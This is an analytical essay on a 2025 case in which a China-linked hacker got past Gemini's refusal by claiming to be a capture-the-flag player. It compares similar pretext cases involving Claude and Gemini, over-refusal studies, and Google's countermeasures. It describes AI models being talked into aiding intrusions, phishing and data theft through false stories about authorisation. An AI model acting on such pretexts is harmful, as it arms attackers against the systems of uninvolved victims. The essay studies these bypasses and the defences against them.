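# How a China-linked hacker posed as a capture-the-flag player to get help from Gemini in 2025

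## What the hacker asked for and what Gemini gave

Gemini is Google's family of AI models and the chat assistant that runs on them. It declines many requests for help breaking into other people's computers. On 5 November 2025, Google reported that a hacker it linked to China was refused such help, but got help after claiming to be playing in a hacking competition.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a survey of how state-backed hackers and criminals were using AI, describes the case. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the Google team that tracks such people by the technical traces they leave. It matches those traces to activity on Google's own services and can then examine what the same people typed into Gemini. It called this user a "China-nexus threat actor", meaning a person or group that carries out hostile activity against computer systems and whose activity GTIG links to China.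 The label does not name a group or an employer.

The GTIG report covers the case in three short paragraphs and a note on countermeasures. Sandra Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence business, retold it the same day in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for security managers, and added one detail about how long it lasted. Press accounts such as iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* drew on the GTIG report. The evidence therefore comes only from Google, which also makes Gemini.

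The hacker claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, in which players break into systems that the organisers built for the purpose. A player who gets in typically finds a hidden piece of text, the "flag", and submits it for points. Students and professionals play to learn, and using an AI model to play is not unusual. Google itself ran a CTF with Airbus in 2025 at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) described it as a contest about people and AI working together, open to various skill levels.

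Three hacking terms recur in Google's account. Phishing means sending deceptive messages that get people to give up passwords or open harmful files. Exploitation means using a software flaw to make a system do something its owner never allowed, such as letting a stranger in. A web shell is a small program an intruder plants on a web server to run commands on it remotely.

### The exchange

The actor began by asking Gemini to identify exploitable flaws on a system that GTIG calls "compromised", meaning someone had already broken into it. GTIG does not state outright that the actor broke in, though that is the natural reading. An intruder has good reason to look for more flaws after getting in, since initial access often carries few privileges.

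Gemini replied, in effect, that a detailed answer would not be safe. Google calls this a "safety response", meaning a reply in which the model declines or limits its help on safety grounds.

The actor then rewrote the request and posed as a participant in a capture-the-flag exercise. This time Gemini returned information that GTIG calls helpful and says "could be misused to exploit the system".

GTIG did not print either request in full, so it is unclear exactly what changed between them. If the actor only added the contest story, then the story by itself turned a refusal into an answer. If the actor also left out the fact that the system was compromised, or asked a narrower question, the story explains only part of the change. GTIG itself treats the story as the cause. Introducing the case, it wrote that hackers had used the CTF story to get information from Gemini that "would otherwise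 be blocked".

According to GTIG, the actor "appeared to learn from this interaction" and kept using the contest story for phishing, exploitation and web shell development. Joyce, the only source for the duration, says this went on for several weeks. The actor began many prompts about exploiting particular software and email services with this story, and Gemini advised on the next steps as if for a contest.

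### The actor's other uses of Gemini

GTIG first reports that the actor used Gemini to write phishing lures, build technical infrastructure, and develop tools for copying data out of a victim's network (data exfiltration). It does not say that the actor got any of this help by posing as a capture-the-flag player.

| Activity | Did Google link it to the CTF claim? | What Gemini returned, by Google's account |
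|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in the compromised system | Yes, after a refusal | Information that could help exploit the system |
| Exploiting particular software and email services | Yes, for many prompts | Advice on next steps |
| Phishing | Yes | No description |
| Web shell development | Yes | No description |
| Writing lures | Not explicitly | No description |
| Building infrastructure | No | No description |
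| Data-theft tools | No | No description |

Lures are part of phishing, so those two rows probably overlap. There is no sign of whether the actor used the capture-the-flag story to get help with infrastructure and data-theft tools, and some of that work may not have needed a story. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) had reported that Gemini helped hackers with everyday jobs like writing text, explaining concepts and simple coding, but that more elaborate or openly malicious tasks triggered safety responses. A script that moves large files between machines looks like office work, unlike the request Gemini refused, which was to find vulnerabilities in somebody's server.

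The table also shows how little evidence there is about what Gemini gave the hacker. Google describes one reply in a phrase and a series of later replies in another. For phishing and web shells, it says only that the actor used the pretext "in support of" the work. Gemini may have written a working web shell, explained how one functions, or sometimes refused.

The same November report describes two other China-linked actors. One is APT41, a long-established group that GTIG describes as backed by the Chinese state. In August 2025 it used Gemini for help with programming, including code for controlling hacked machines and for disguising what a program does. GTIG doesn't name the other, calling it only a "suspected China-nexus actor", which is easily confused with the label in the CTF case. That actor used Gemini through several stages of an intrusion and sought help with systems it did not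 know well, including cloud services. GTIG doesn't mention either actor using a CTF contest as a pretext.

### What Google left out

Google did not name the group behind the CTF prompts or say that it worked for the Chinese government. Elsewhere in the report, GTIG names several groups and says which governments back them, so it may have called this one only "China-nexus" because it could not be more specific or chose not to be.

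Google also did not identify any victim, even by country or industry. It gave no dates beyond Joyce's "several weeks", although it dated other episodes to June and August 2025, and it described the number of prompts only as "many". It did not disclose the version of Gemini either. Models differ in what they refuse, so without the version nobody outside Google can test how the same model handles similar requests. GTIG did name the exact Gemini model used by one piece of experimental malware, so it has no general rule against giving such details.

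The largest gap in the evidence is what Gemini replied. "Helpful information" could mean a list of well-known flaws that any search engine would find, or instructions fitted to the specific machine the actor was inside. GTIG's words "information" and "advice" suggest explanation more than finished code, but GTIG also says in its introduction to the case that the pretext enabled "tool development", which suggests that at least some code resulted.

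Google did not report whether any attack succeeded because of Gemini's help, and "could be misused" describes only a possibility. The team's later work suggests that it may not have known. In the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the team wrote that its understanding of how hackers' use of Gemini carried over into real operations had improved in the last quarter of 2025, because it had begun to see direct and indirect links between the two. Its examples involve other hacking groups. The CTF actor does not appear in that edition or the next one, published in May 2026.

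Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because naming a victim can harm the victim and printing Gemini's replies would give every reader the same material. Those reasons apply less clearly to leaving out the dates, the model version and a rough count of prompts.

Google is also vague about how many hackers told this story. Its list of key findings says "actors" posed as students in a CTF competition or as security researchers, while the detailed account covers a single actor who posed as a participant. The mention of students may blend two cases, since an Iranian group in the same report claimed to be doing university work. iTnews warned about hackers posing as CTF students, and Google (2025), in a short announcement of the report, listed "students, researchers" without mentioning contests.

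GTIG titled the case "Identifying as a CTF Player to Enable Research for Mass Exploitation". Mass exploitation normally means using one flaw against a great many systems, but the text under this subheading describes only one compromised system and prompts about particular software and email services. GTIG's analysts may have reasoned that a flaw in a widely used email service would expose many systems at once, or they may have seen evidence of a large campaign and withheld it. Because the published text gives no facts to support "mass exploitation", the phrase should not count as a finding about what the actor did.

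A sentence in the note on countermeasures is odd in a different way. There GTIG wrote that Gemini's guardrails "provided safety responses during this activity", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the guardrails worked. Strictly, the sentence is true: the first request did get a safety response, and others may have too. But the same page reports that Gemini helped after that first refusal, and kept giving advice on exploitation when the actor reused the claim. What would settle the matter is the share of prompts that Gemini refused, and Google did not give it. (The same note adds that Google disabled the actor's accounts and other assets and strengthened its safeguards afterwards.)

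### The January 2025 baseline

GTIG had examined hackers' use of Gemini once before, in its January 2025 report. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* cites a Google spokesperson as saying that the research took place during 2024. It covered government-backed groups from more than 20 countries, including more than 20 Chinese groups. GTIG compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator trying to save time, but many of the tasks would help an intruder get deeper into a network.

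GTIG saw no original or persistent attempts to trick the model. Some hackers reworded a refused prompt or simply sent it again. In a handful of cases, they pasted in a publicly available jailbreak from the internet, a text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, and added their own request at the end. One group tried this for two coding tasks. Gemini wrote harmless code that converts text from one format to another, but refused when the group asked for the same thing in a different programming language. The group then tried another public jailbreak to get a tool for flooding websites with traffic, was refused again, and abandoned the session.

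GTIG reported that all of these attempts failed. In its discussion of jailbreaks, it added that Gemini had produced no malware and nothing else that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign. Lazzaro (2025) gave much the same account in the Fortune article *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet*.

In January, the hackers tried to get around Gemini's safeguards and got nothing useful. In November, one of them got information that Google thought could help break into a system. The method was hardly more advanced. Claiming to be in a CTF contest takes less technical effort than finding a jailbreak online, and it closely resembles the rewording that GTIG had dismissed as basic. But this time the hacker posed as someone with a legitimate reason to ask, and that worked where cruder rewording had failed.

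The two reports may differ less than they seem to, however, because GTIG could count only the tricks it recognised. One of its January examples is an Iranian group, APT42, that asked Gemini for help preparing training material for a "red team", a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its security. GTIG took this as a sign that APT42 was studying how to use AI for attacks. It did not classify the red team as a pretext or report whether the team existed. Some of the hackers of 2024 may already have been giving Gemini false reasons for their questions, in prompts that looked too ordinary for anyone to classify as evasion.

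## Why a false purpose is hard to detect

A pretext is a false claim about who is asking, or why, that someone makes to get help the model would otherwise refuse. According to GTIG, the actor used the contest story as a pretext, and Gemini answered as if it were true.

Hackers often combine pretexts with two other techniques. One is to split an attack into small requests that each look harmless. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) call this request segmentation in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. It requires no lie, because someone who asks how to list the files on a server, and later how to compress them, has claimed nothing. The other technique is to give the model a role, such as senior security auditor. This is an instruction, so it cannot be true or false, and honest users often do it to get better answers.

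A pretext is harder to deal with than a split task or an assigned role because it is a claim about the outside world that the model usually cannot check. A provider can spot a split task by looking at many requests together, and a model can disregard its assigned role when it decides what is safe.

### The identical-prompt argument

The argument that no model could reliably catch such a lie goes like this:

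1. The model sees only text. It cannot see the user's contract or employer, and any document the user uploads also comes from the user.
2. An honest contest player and an intruder can send exactly the same text.
3. A rule that looks only at the text gives the same result whenever the text is the same.
4. So the rule must either help both people or refuse both.

(Models vary their answers somewhat at random, so one of the two may get help and the other a refusal, but the odds are the same for both.)

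In its note on countermeasures, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the actor's prompts would have been "benign inquiries" if a real participant had sent them. This view suits Google, since it makes Gemini's answers look reasonable. But Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, likewise argue that nobody can reliably work out a user's intent from the request alone.

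Saying that a request is for a capture-the-flag contest doesn't prove it, because an intruder can say so as easily as a player can. The claim is evidence only to the extent that honest people are more likely than liars to make it. It may have been fairly good evidence when few attackers had thought of it, but it gets weaker as more of them learn that it works.

A rule for answering a given message applies to everyone who might send it. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 senders are honest and one is an intruder. Helping all 1,000 is worthwhile as long as the harm from helping the intruder is less than 999 times the average benefit to an honest sender. Explaining a well-known flaw probably meets that condition, but providing a finished attack on a hospital's network may not. Google has not published an estimate of how many users are lying when they tell Gemini they are in a contest.

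Refusing everyone would also deny help to people with legitimate purposes. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the three models they studied, all from 2024, refused or gave watered-down help 12.2% of the time. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% for the rest. It was 43.8% for system hardening, which means making a system more difficult to attack.

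### Four people with the same question

Four people could type the same question into a chatbot, asking how someone would break into a mail server using a published flaw in the version it runs.

The contest player is looking at a server that the organisers deliberately set up with this flaw. The student has read about the flaw in a course, wants to understand it, and may not have a server. A company is paying the contracted tester to attack its own mail server before a criminal does. The intruder has found someone else's server.

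A good answer for the player, the tester or the student is also a good answer for the intruder. The player and the tester have permission to break in, the student may not be breaking into anything, and the intruder has no permission, but these differences don't appear in the question.

The tester is the hardest of the four to write a rule for. A rule that allows help with practice systems and forbids it with real ones would stop the intruder, but it would also stop the tester, whose target is a real company's server in daily use. It might also wrongly block the player, since contest organisers often use the same software that companies run.

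The model could ask which contest the user is playing in, or who signed the contract. An honest person can usually answer, though a student may have no paperwork. But a prepared intruder can also answer by inventing a contest or forging a letter. Such questions still have some value, because a liar has to keep the story consistent and could slip with each added detail.

### What the text and the account can reveal

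The four-person example assumes identical prompts, but real prompts often differ. This actor's first request must have looked risky, since Gemini refused it, although GTIG does not say whether the actor told Gemini that the system was compromised. GTIG writes that the actor "then continued" by recasting the request, which suggests that both messages were part of one conversation. If they were, the identical-prompt argument would not excuse Gemini's answer, because the refused request was still in the conversation and gave a reason to doubt the contest story.

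Saying after a refusal that the task is only for a contest is debatable grounds for suspicion, since a real player would naturally say the same. Even if the user said openly that the system was compromised, that would not prove the contest was invented, because attackers break into the defenders' machines in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied.

The later prompts concerned particular software and email services. Naming a real product is weak evidence of a false purpose, for the reason given above. A request for help attacking a public email service would be more suspicious, because contest organisers cannot permit attacks on a service they don't own. GTIG does not make clear whether it means such services or mail software that anyone can install. Requests for help with phishing fit the capture-the-flag story worst, since most contests have no real recipients to deceive.

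A model can catch a liar whose request contradicts the story. A more careful liar would ask only what a real capture-the-flag player might ask, so the request would not reveal the lie.

Linder and colleagues propose that the provider ignore the stated purpose and judge a request by its technical content: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much skill it would supply, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. In their examples, checking private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, writing a program that exploits those flaws contributes much more, and finding targets on the internet and running the program against them is close to a complete attack. Under such a policy, an attacker gains nothing by lying about the purpose, but a contracted tester also gains nothing by stating it truthfully.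 Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can get around a policy that judges each prompt separately by splitting the task across several prompts.

Unlike the model, the provider can see the account's history and whether the same story keeps turning up with unrelated targets. Many contests last a day or a weekend, so several weeks of contest questions might look odd, although keen players enter one contest after another. Joyce wrote that Google's knowledge of government-backed hackers and their campaigns can supply the context needed to recognise activity that supports an attack. That knowledge must have helped here, since GTIG linked the user to China. But Gemini still helped the user for several weeks, and such knowledge is no use against an intruder whom nobody is tracking yet.

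### Other hackers who used false claims

GTIG's November 2025 report also describes TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-backed group that ran into safety responses while using Gemini for research on custom malware. Its members claimed to be students finishing a university project, or to be writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. GTIG does not say whether any of these claims worked. The group revealed itself when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of a server it used to control hacked machines. Google used this information to help disrupt the campaign.

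*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which a false claim seems to have had greater consequences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. They used it to target roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, so it is hard to say how much the false claim about their employer contributed. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

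Outsiders doubted parts of this account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who criticised the complete lack of indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that other defenders could use to look for the same intruder. Daniel Card, a security researcher, dismissed the report as marketing. The critics mainly disputed Anthropic's claims about the campaign's importance and how much of it the AI had done, but the story about the false employer also comes only from Anthropic.

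Evidence about a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 comes from outside the AI companies. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found records of the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible data. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to people who find flaws in their systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, and replied that a genuine bounty hunter needs to document the work, not hide it. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the guardrails.

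The bug-bounty claim was not enough in this case. Claude noticed that the request contradicted the story, a slip that a model can catch from text alone, but it helped after the attackers changed their method. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) said that getting past the guardrails took about 40 minutes and that the attackers posed as legitimate testers. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…* quoted Gambit as saying that Claude resisted some requests throughout the campaign and asked for evidence of authorisation.

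The published figures for this breach need some care:

- **Taxpayers.** Gambit's post speaks of 195 million "identities". Mexico has only about 130 million people, so this must be a count of records, as Claims Journal describes it.
- **Civil records.** The post lists just 295 records of births, deaths and marriages, and Live Science repeats the number. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican…*, which draws on a longer report that Gambit published in April, gives over 220 million for Mexico City. The post has probably lost the word "million".
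- **Attackers.** Hackread describes a lone hacker, while Gambit's post describes a small group.
- **Victims.** Gambit counts nine institutions. Mexico's electoral institute, which Gambit named as a victim, said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected.

Gambit announced $61 million in funding along with its findings, so it had a reason to want attention. But Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated, banned the accounts and found that the user had got past Claude's guardrails.

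Google has described two later cases in less detail. In one, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported in February 2026 that APT31, a group based in China, had posed as a security researcher and asked Gemini to analyse ways of attacking specific targets in the United States. GTIG said that this blurred the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets. GTIG wrote that activity by APT31 and several other groups had triggered safety responses, but it did not say which of APT31's requests Gemini had refused, whether Gemini had helped with any, or whether an attack followed.

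In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a group it calls UNC2814, which was looking for flaws in router software and file-transfer programs. The group told Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be auditing a device. GTIG treated the combination as an attempt to get around the safeguards. It did not report a refusal or a successful attack.

### Did the false claim change the answer?

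In flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, security writer Davi Ottenheimer objected that GTIG had labelled the UNC2814 prompt by who sent it. He wrote that nobody would have flagged the same words from one of Google's own analysts or an engineer at the router company. To show that the framing got around a safeguard, GTIG would have to show that Gemini refuses the same request without the framing, and it published no such test. Ottenheimer added that the sender's claim may even have been true, since hackers who work for governments are often skilled security researchers.

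I think he is right about the missing test. Without a refusal to compare with, we can't know whether the auditor story made a difference, because Gemini might have answered the question without it.

His complaint about labelling by sender is weaker. If an honest researcher and a hostile one can send the same words, a company can judge only by the sender, and it has good reason to close an account it knows belongs to an intruder. Knowing the sender can show that the use was hostile, but not that the wording tricked the model. GTIG's account of UNC2814 conflates the two.

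The CTF case does better on Ottenheimer's test because Gemini refused before the actor claimed to be a CTF player. But it offers only one comparison, between two requests whose full wording is unknown, and Gemini might have answered the original prompt differently if the actor had sent it again.

A controlled comparison would deal with both problems. A tester would write each of a set of requests four ways, with and without the contest story, and with and without a statement that the system is compromised. The tester would then send each one many times to the same version of Gemini and count the refusals. This would separate the effect of the story from the effect of leaving out that statement. Someone would also have to grade the answers, since a vague reply is not a refusal but gives an intruder very little help.

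In a related experiment, Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different opening words. All three refused one request and carried out the other. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models, including a small version of Gemini, attacked a test system after being told that the testing was authorised. Whenever a model refused, it went ahead after being told once more that the work was authorised. In every run, the models were told this at the start, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done otherwise.

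Two other studies point the opposite way. Campbell and colleagues found that prompts mentioning authorisation were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those that didn't. Students may have mentioned it mostly when a request already looked risky, which would explain some of the gap. When the researchers removed the mention from refused prompts, the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is closer to a controlled test, but if only the refused prompts were retried, some of the drop could be chance. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect outside hacking, with four small models refusing more often when an unverifiable claim of authority came before the question.

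A claim of good purpose can evidently make a model more suspicious as well as more helpful, perhaps because models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. The effect seems to depend on the model and the wording, so these results can't replace a test of the contest story on the version of Gemini that the actor used. Google could run that test because it has the original prompts and the records of which model answered them.

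## What Google did and whether it held

Google reported that it had disabled the "assets" tied to the actor's activity, strengthened its classifiers (separate automated systems that label prompts or replies as likely misuse) and changed Gemini itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives no dates for these steps, but Google had taken all three by 5 November 2025.

### The three measures

GTIG does not define "assets", but the word probably covers the actor's accounts and any projects the actor set up to call Gemini from their own software. Elsewhere in the same report, GTIG writes of disabling "projects and accounts".

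Disabling an account prevents further prompts from it, but the user keeps the answers already received, and this actor had several weeks' worth. The actor also knew that posing as a capture-the-flag player had worked, and could try it again from a new account or tell a colleague.

Closing an account early also has a drawback, because a user who has lost access can't reveal information such as the server address TEMP.Zagros gave away. GTIG does not say whether it took weeks to notice the CTF actor or noticed sooner and kept watching.

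A classifier can check a prompt before Gemini answers, or a reply before the user sees it, and block either one. It can also flag the conversation for staff to review later, after Gemini has already helped the user. Google did not say which kind of classifier it strengthened. Because a classifier is separate from Gemini, Google can update it without retraining the model.

Changing the model usually means training it further on example requests paired with the right responses, so that Gemini itself becomes more likely to decline. The change takes effect when Google releases the retrained version. Developers can choose a particular version of Gemini, so an older one might keep answering as before until Google updates or withdraws it.

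Both changes also affect honest players. The size of the effect depends on what Google meant by saying the changes help Gemini "deny assistance with these types of attacks". If Gemini is now more likely to refuse requests presented as part of a contest, a hacker could claim to be doing coursework instead. If it now withholds advice on exploitation whatever the reason given, that claim would fail, but real players would lose the advice too.

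### The standard wording

The November 2025 report has seven notes on countermeasures, which all say in nearly the same words that Google strengthened "both classifiers and the model itself". One of them follows a passage about propagandists who used Gemini to write articles, and it also says that Gemini will refuse "these types of attacks". Google Threat Intelligence Group changed this wording to "this type of misuse" in its February 2026 edition. That edition's note on hackers says Google disrupted campaigns "based on their operational security failures", meaning the hackers' own mistakes in hiding their work. The phrase fits TEMP.Zagros, and it appeared in the November note about that group, but the February edition describes no such mistake in the cases its note covers.

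Google described its response in each case with the same stock sentence, which is poor evidence of what changed for contest stories, though Google may well have done careful, specific work each time. Better evidence would be the share of hostile contest-framed prompts that Gemini refused before and after the changes. The same two figures for honest players would also be needed, because a model that refuses every player would also stop the hacker. Google has published none of these figures for the CTF case.

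### The white paper Google cites

GTIG refers readers to a white paper called "Advancing Gemini's Security Safeguards" for details of how Google protects Gemini. However, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) is a blog post from Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops Gemini. It introduces the white paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Both were published in May 2025, about half a year before the CTF report, and address a different problem.

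In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read for someone else. For example, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send private data to a stranger. The CTF case was different because the attacker was the user and lied to Gemini in the request.

Google DeepMind describes training Gemini on a large set of realistic attacks so that it would ignore the hidden instruction and carry out the user's original request. That is the wrong response when the user is the attacker, so this training gives no reason to expect that Gemini would doubt a user's claim to be playing in a contest.

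Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) may be using the term "prompt injection" more loosely. In May 2026, it called the false stories hackers tell Gemini part of "a simple form of prompt injection", which might explain why it cited the same title again in February 2026. The results on hidden instructions still don't show how Gemini responds when users lie about their purpose.

DeepMind found that some defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse once the attacks were adapted to them, and it warned that testing only on fixed attacks gives a false sense of security. Testing the new Gemini on the CTF actor's old prompts would have the same weakness, since this actor had already changed its approach after one refusal. DeepMind also reported that its training made hidden instructions succeed less often without significantly harming Gemini's normal work. For the contest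 story, one would likewise want to know whether it now succeeds less often and whether stopping it harms normal work.

### Why a good classifier still raises mostly false alarms

When hostile prompts are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if it rarely makes mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose Gemini receives 1,000,000 prompts that mention a capture-the-flag contest, and threat actors send 100 of them. A classifier catches 90% of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

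It then raises 90 correct alarms. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 prompts, or 9,999, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what Google does after an alarm. If Gemini only declines the flagged prompt, honest players lose 1% of their answers, much less than the 12.2% that Campbell and colleagues found among students defending real systems. If staff review every alarm, they read about 112 conversations for each hostile one. If Google closes every flagged account, nearly everyone it shuts out could be honest.

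The example also assumes that hostile prompts look different from honest ones, which makes the classifier look more effective. If a threat actor writes exactly what a player would write, the classifier will flag both at the same rate. The table adds this case and a third, in which Google already knows something about the accounts.

| Invented case | Hostile prompts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
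|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 prompts, hostile ones look different | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All 1,000,000 prompts, hostile ones look the same | 100 | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Only 250 prompts, from accounts with some link to known hackers | 50 | 45 | 2 | 96% |

The classifier is no better in the third case than in the first. The improvement comes from threat intelligence, such as knowledge of which servers a hacking group uses, which narrows a million prompts down to 250, of which 50 are hostile. But Google never checks the other 50 hostile prompts, because they come from people nobody is tracking.

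Account history can also help filter out false alarms. Suppose the million prompts come from 10,000 accounts, each sending 100, and one account belongs to the threat actor. The classifier from the first case flags about 90 of that account's prompts and, on average, one from each honest account. Google could look only at accounts with ten or more alarms. If false alarms fell at random, an honest account would almost never reach ten.

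Ten alarms on one account are far better evidence than one, even though false alarms don't fall quite at random. A keen player who practises on mail servers every evening will keep sending similar prompts and may set off the same false alarm each time.

The proportion of hostile prompts isn't public. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned from Claude over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a rough sense of scale. The count may not include every account banned for this reason, and it leaves out any that Anthropic missed, but it is small for a widely used chatbot.

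### False stories after the changes

Hackers kept telling Gemini false stories, as the cases of APT31 and UNC2814 show. Neither group is known to have claimed to be in a contest, so these cases don't show that the CTF claim still works. APT31's prompts may also be older than the fix, because Google announced its changes in early November 2025 and the February 2026 edition covers the last three months of that year.

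Google's safeguards appear to have worked better against UNC795, a China-based group described in the same edition. The group used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research for its intrusions. GTIG wrote that this activity triggered safety systems and that Gemini "did not comply" when the group tried to create things that broke Google's policies. GTIG does not mention a false story, so the case does not show whether Gemini has become better at resisting one. The refusals evidently did not drive the group away, since GTIG says the group relied heavily on Gemini throughout its attacks.

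Some hackers may not need a cover story to get help from Gemini. GTIG also described malware, found in September 2025, that prompts Gemini for short pieces of code and uses them to download and run more malware. GTIG judged that anyone who didn't know about the malware that sent such a prompt would be unlikely to consider it malicious. Training Gemini to doubt contest stories would make no difference here, because the prompt doesn't include one.

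In May 2026 Google still named the same three measures: classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts. GTIG wrote that month that hackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". That may be true, but it is not very reassuring about pretexts, because the actor got helpful information from Gemini by claiming to be in a contest, which took no breakthrough.

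### Disposable accounts

Account bans have become easier to get around. GTIG reported in its May 2026 edition that UNC6201, a China-nexus group, had tried to use a publicly available program that automatically opens premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, another China-nexus group, used software that pools accounts from several AI companies. GTIG did not connect either group to the CTF case.

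A hacker with a steady supply of accounts loses little when Google closes one. The supply also makes account history an unreliable sign of misuse. If the threat actor in the invented example spreads its 100 prompts over 100 accounts, each account gets at most one alarm, which is the average for an honest account. Pooling several people's requests through one account can also hide what any one of them is doing.

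GTIG suggests that AI companies analyse data about the network infrastructure behind these pooling services. If a hundred new accounts connect through the same relay, a company could count their alarms together. It would have to be careful, since honest people also use such services, some of them to share costs.

Hackers can also use other people's accounts. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising GTIG's September 2026 edition, reported growing underground demand for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials, with prices more than doubling in 2026. A stolen account comes with its owner's innocent history, which is worse for Google than no history. Prices might have risen because bans have made access scarcer, but they might equally have risen because more criminals want AI now that it does more for them.

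### Models that Google does not run

All three measures depend on the hacker using Google's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing its use. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on hackers who avoided the AI companies in this way. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the suspected operators as UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group that has targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America. The operators installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had already broken into, and ran it on the victims' computers.

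When hackers use a model like that, Google has no account to disable and can't run a classifier on their prompts. The developer also can't retrain a copy that somebody has already downloaded. The model may still refuse some requests, but the hackers can try as many cover stories as they like without anyone at an AI company noticing, or retrain the model themselves until it stops refusing. As Ticong points out, detection then depends more on the victim's own security. Victims could look for signs such as an unexplained rise in computing use.

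The evidence does not show that Google's bans pushed hackers into this. UNC6508 also got free computing power, which is reason enough. And state-backed hackers were using open-weight models before Google announced its changes. In June 2025, GTIG found that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was using malware in Ukraine that got its commands from one. That model ran on an outside company's service, so the company could still cut off access, but UNC6508's suspected set-up had no such provider.

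By November 2026 the speed of attacks had also become a problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that month that hackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to systems in which several AI agents work together on their own. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported that these tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one of them exploited known flaws without human input. The CTF actor typed questions for several weeks, which gave Google time to notice and close the accounts. An automated attack may be over before anyone reviews the first alarm, so the company whose model it uses would have to rely mainly on safeguards that work before the model answers.

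## What usage policies can do about unverified claims

A usage policy is a provider's rules on what people may use its AI for. Google's policy prohibits the help this actor wanted, but it could allow the purpose the actor claimed.

### Google's rules and exceptions

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to compromise the security of Google's services or anyone else's. The ban covers content that facilitates phishing, malware, or harm to other people's infrastructure. Users also may not get around safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". Google last changed the text on 17 December 2024. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the revision named phishing and malware explicitly and added exceptions, but did not change enforcement.

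The policy covers exceptions in one sentence. Google "may" make them on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The policy gives no way to apply for one. When someone types a request into a chat, Gemini and its classifiers have to decide within seconds.

A hacking contest easily counts as "educational". A contracted tester's work fits less well and might have to qualify as a public benefit instead. Google's security rule doesn't mention the system owner's permission, although that permission is what separates the tester from an intruder. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbids its security customers from compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation they have. The rule also covers dual-use activity, meaning work that can serve both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's rule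 uses a better test, but a prompt doesn't prove to either company that the user has permission.

A purpose can make a use acceptable, but the user is the one who states that purpose. The CTF actor broke Google's rules by seeking help with phishing and by deceiving the model. To apply those rules before answering, Gemini had to detect that the contest was invented, but an honest player could have sent the same text.

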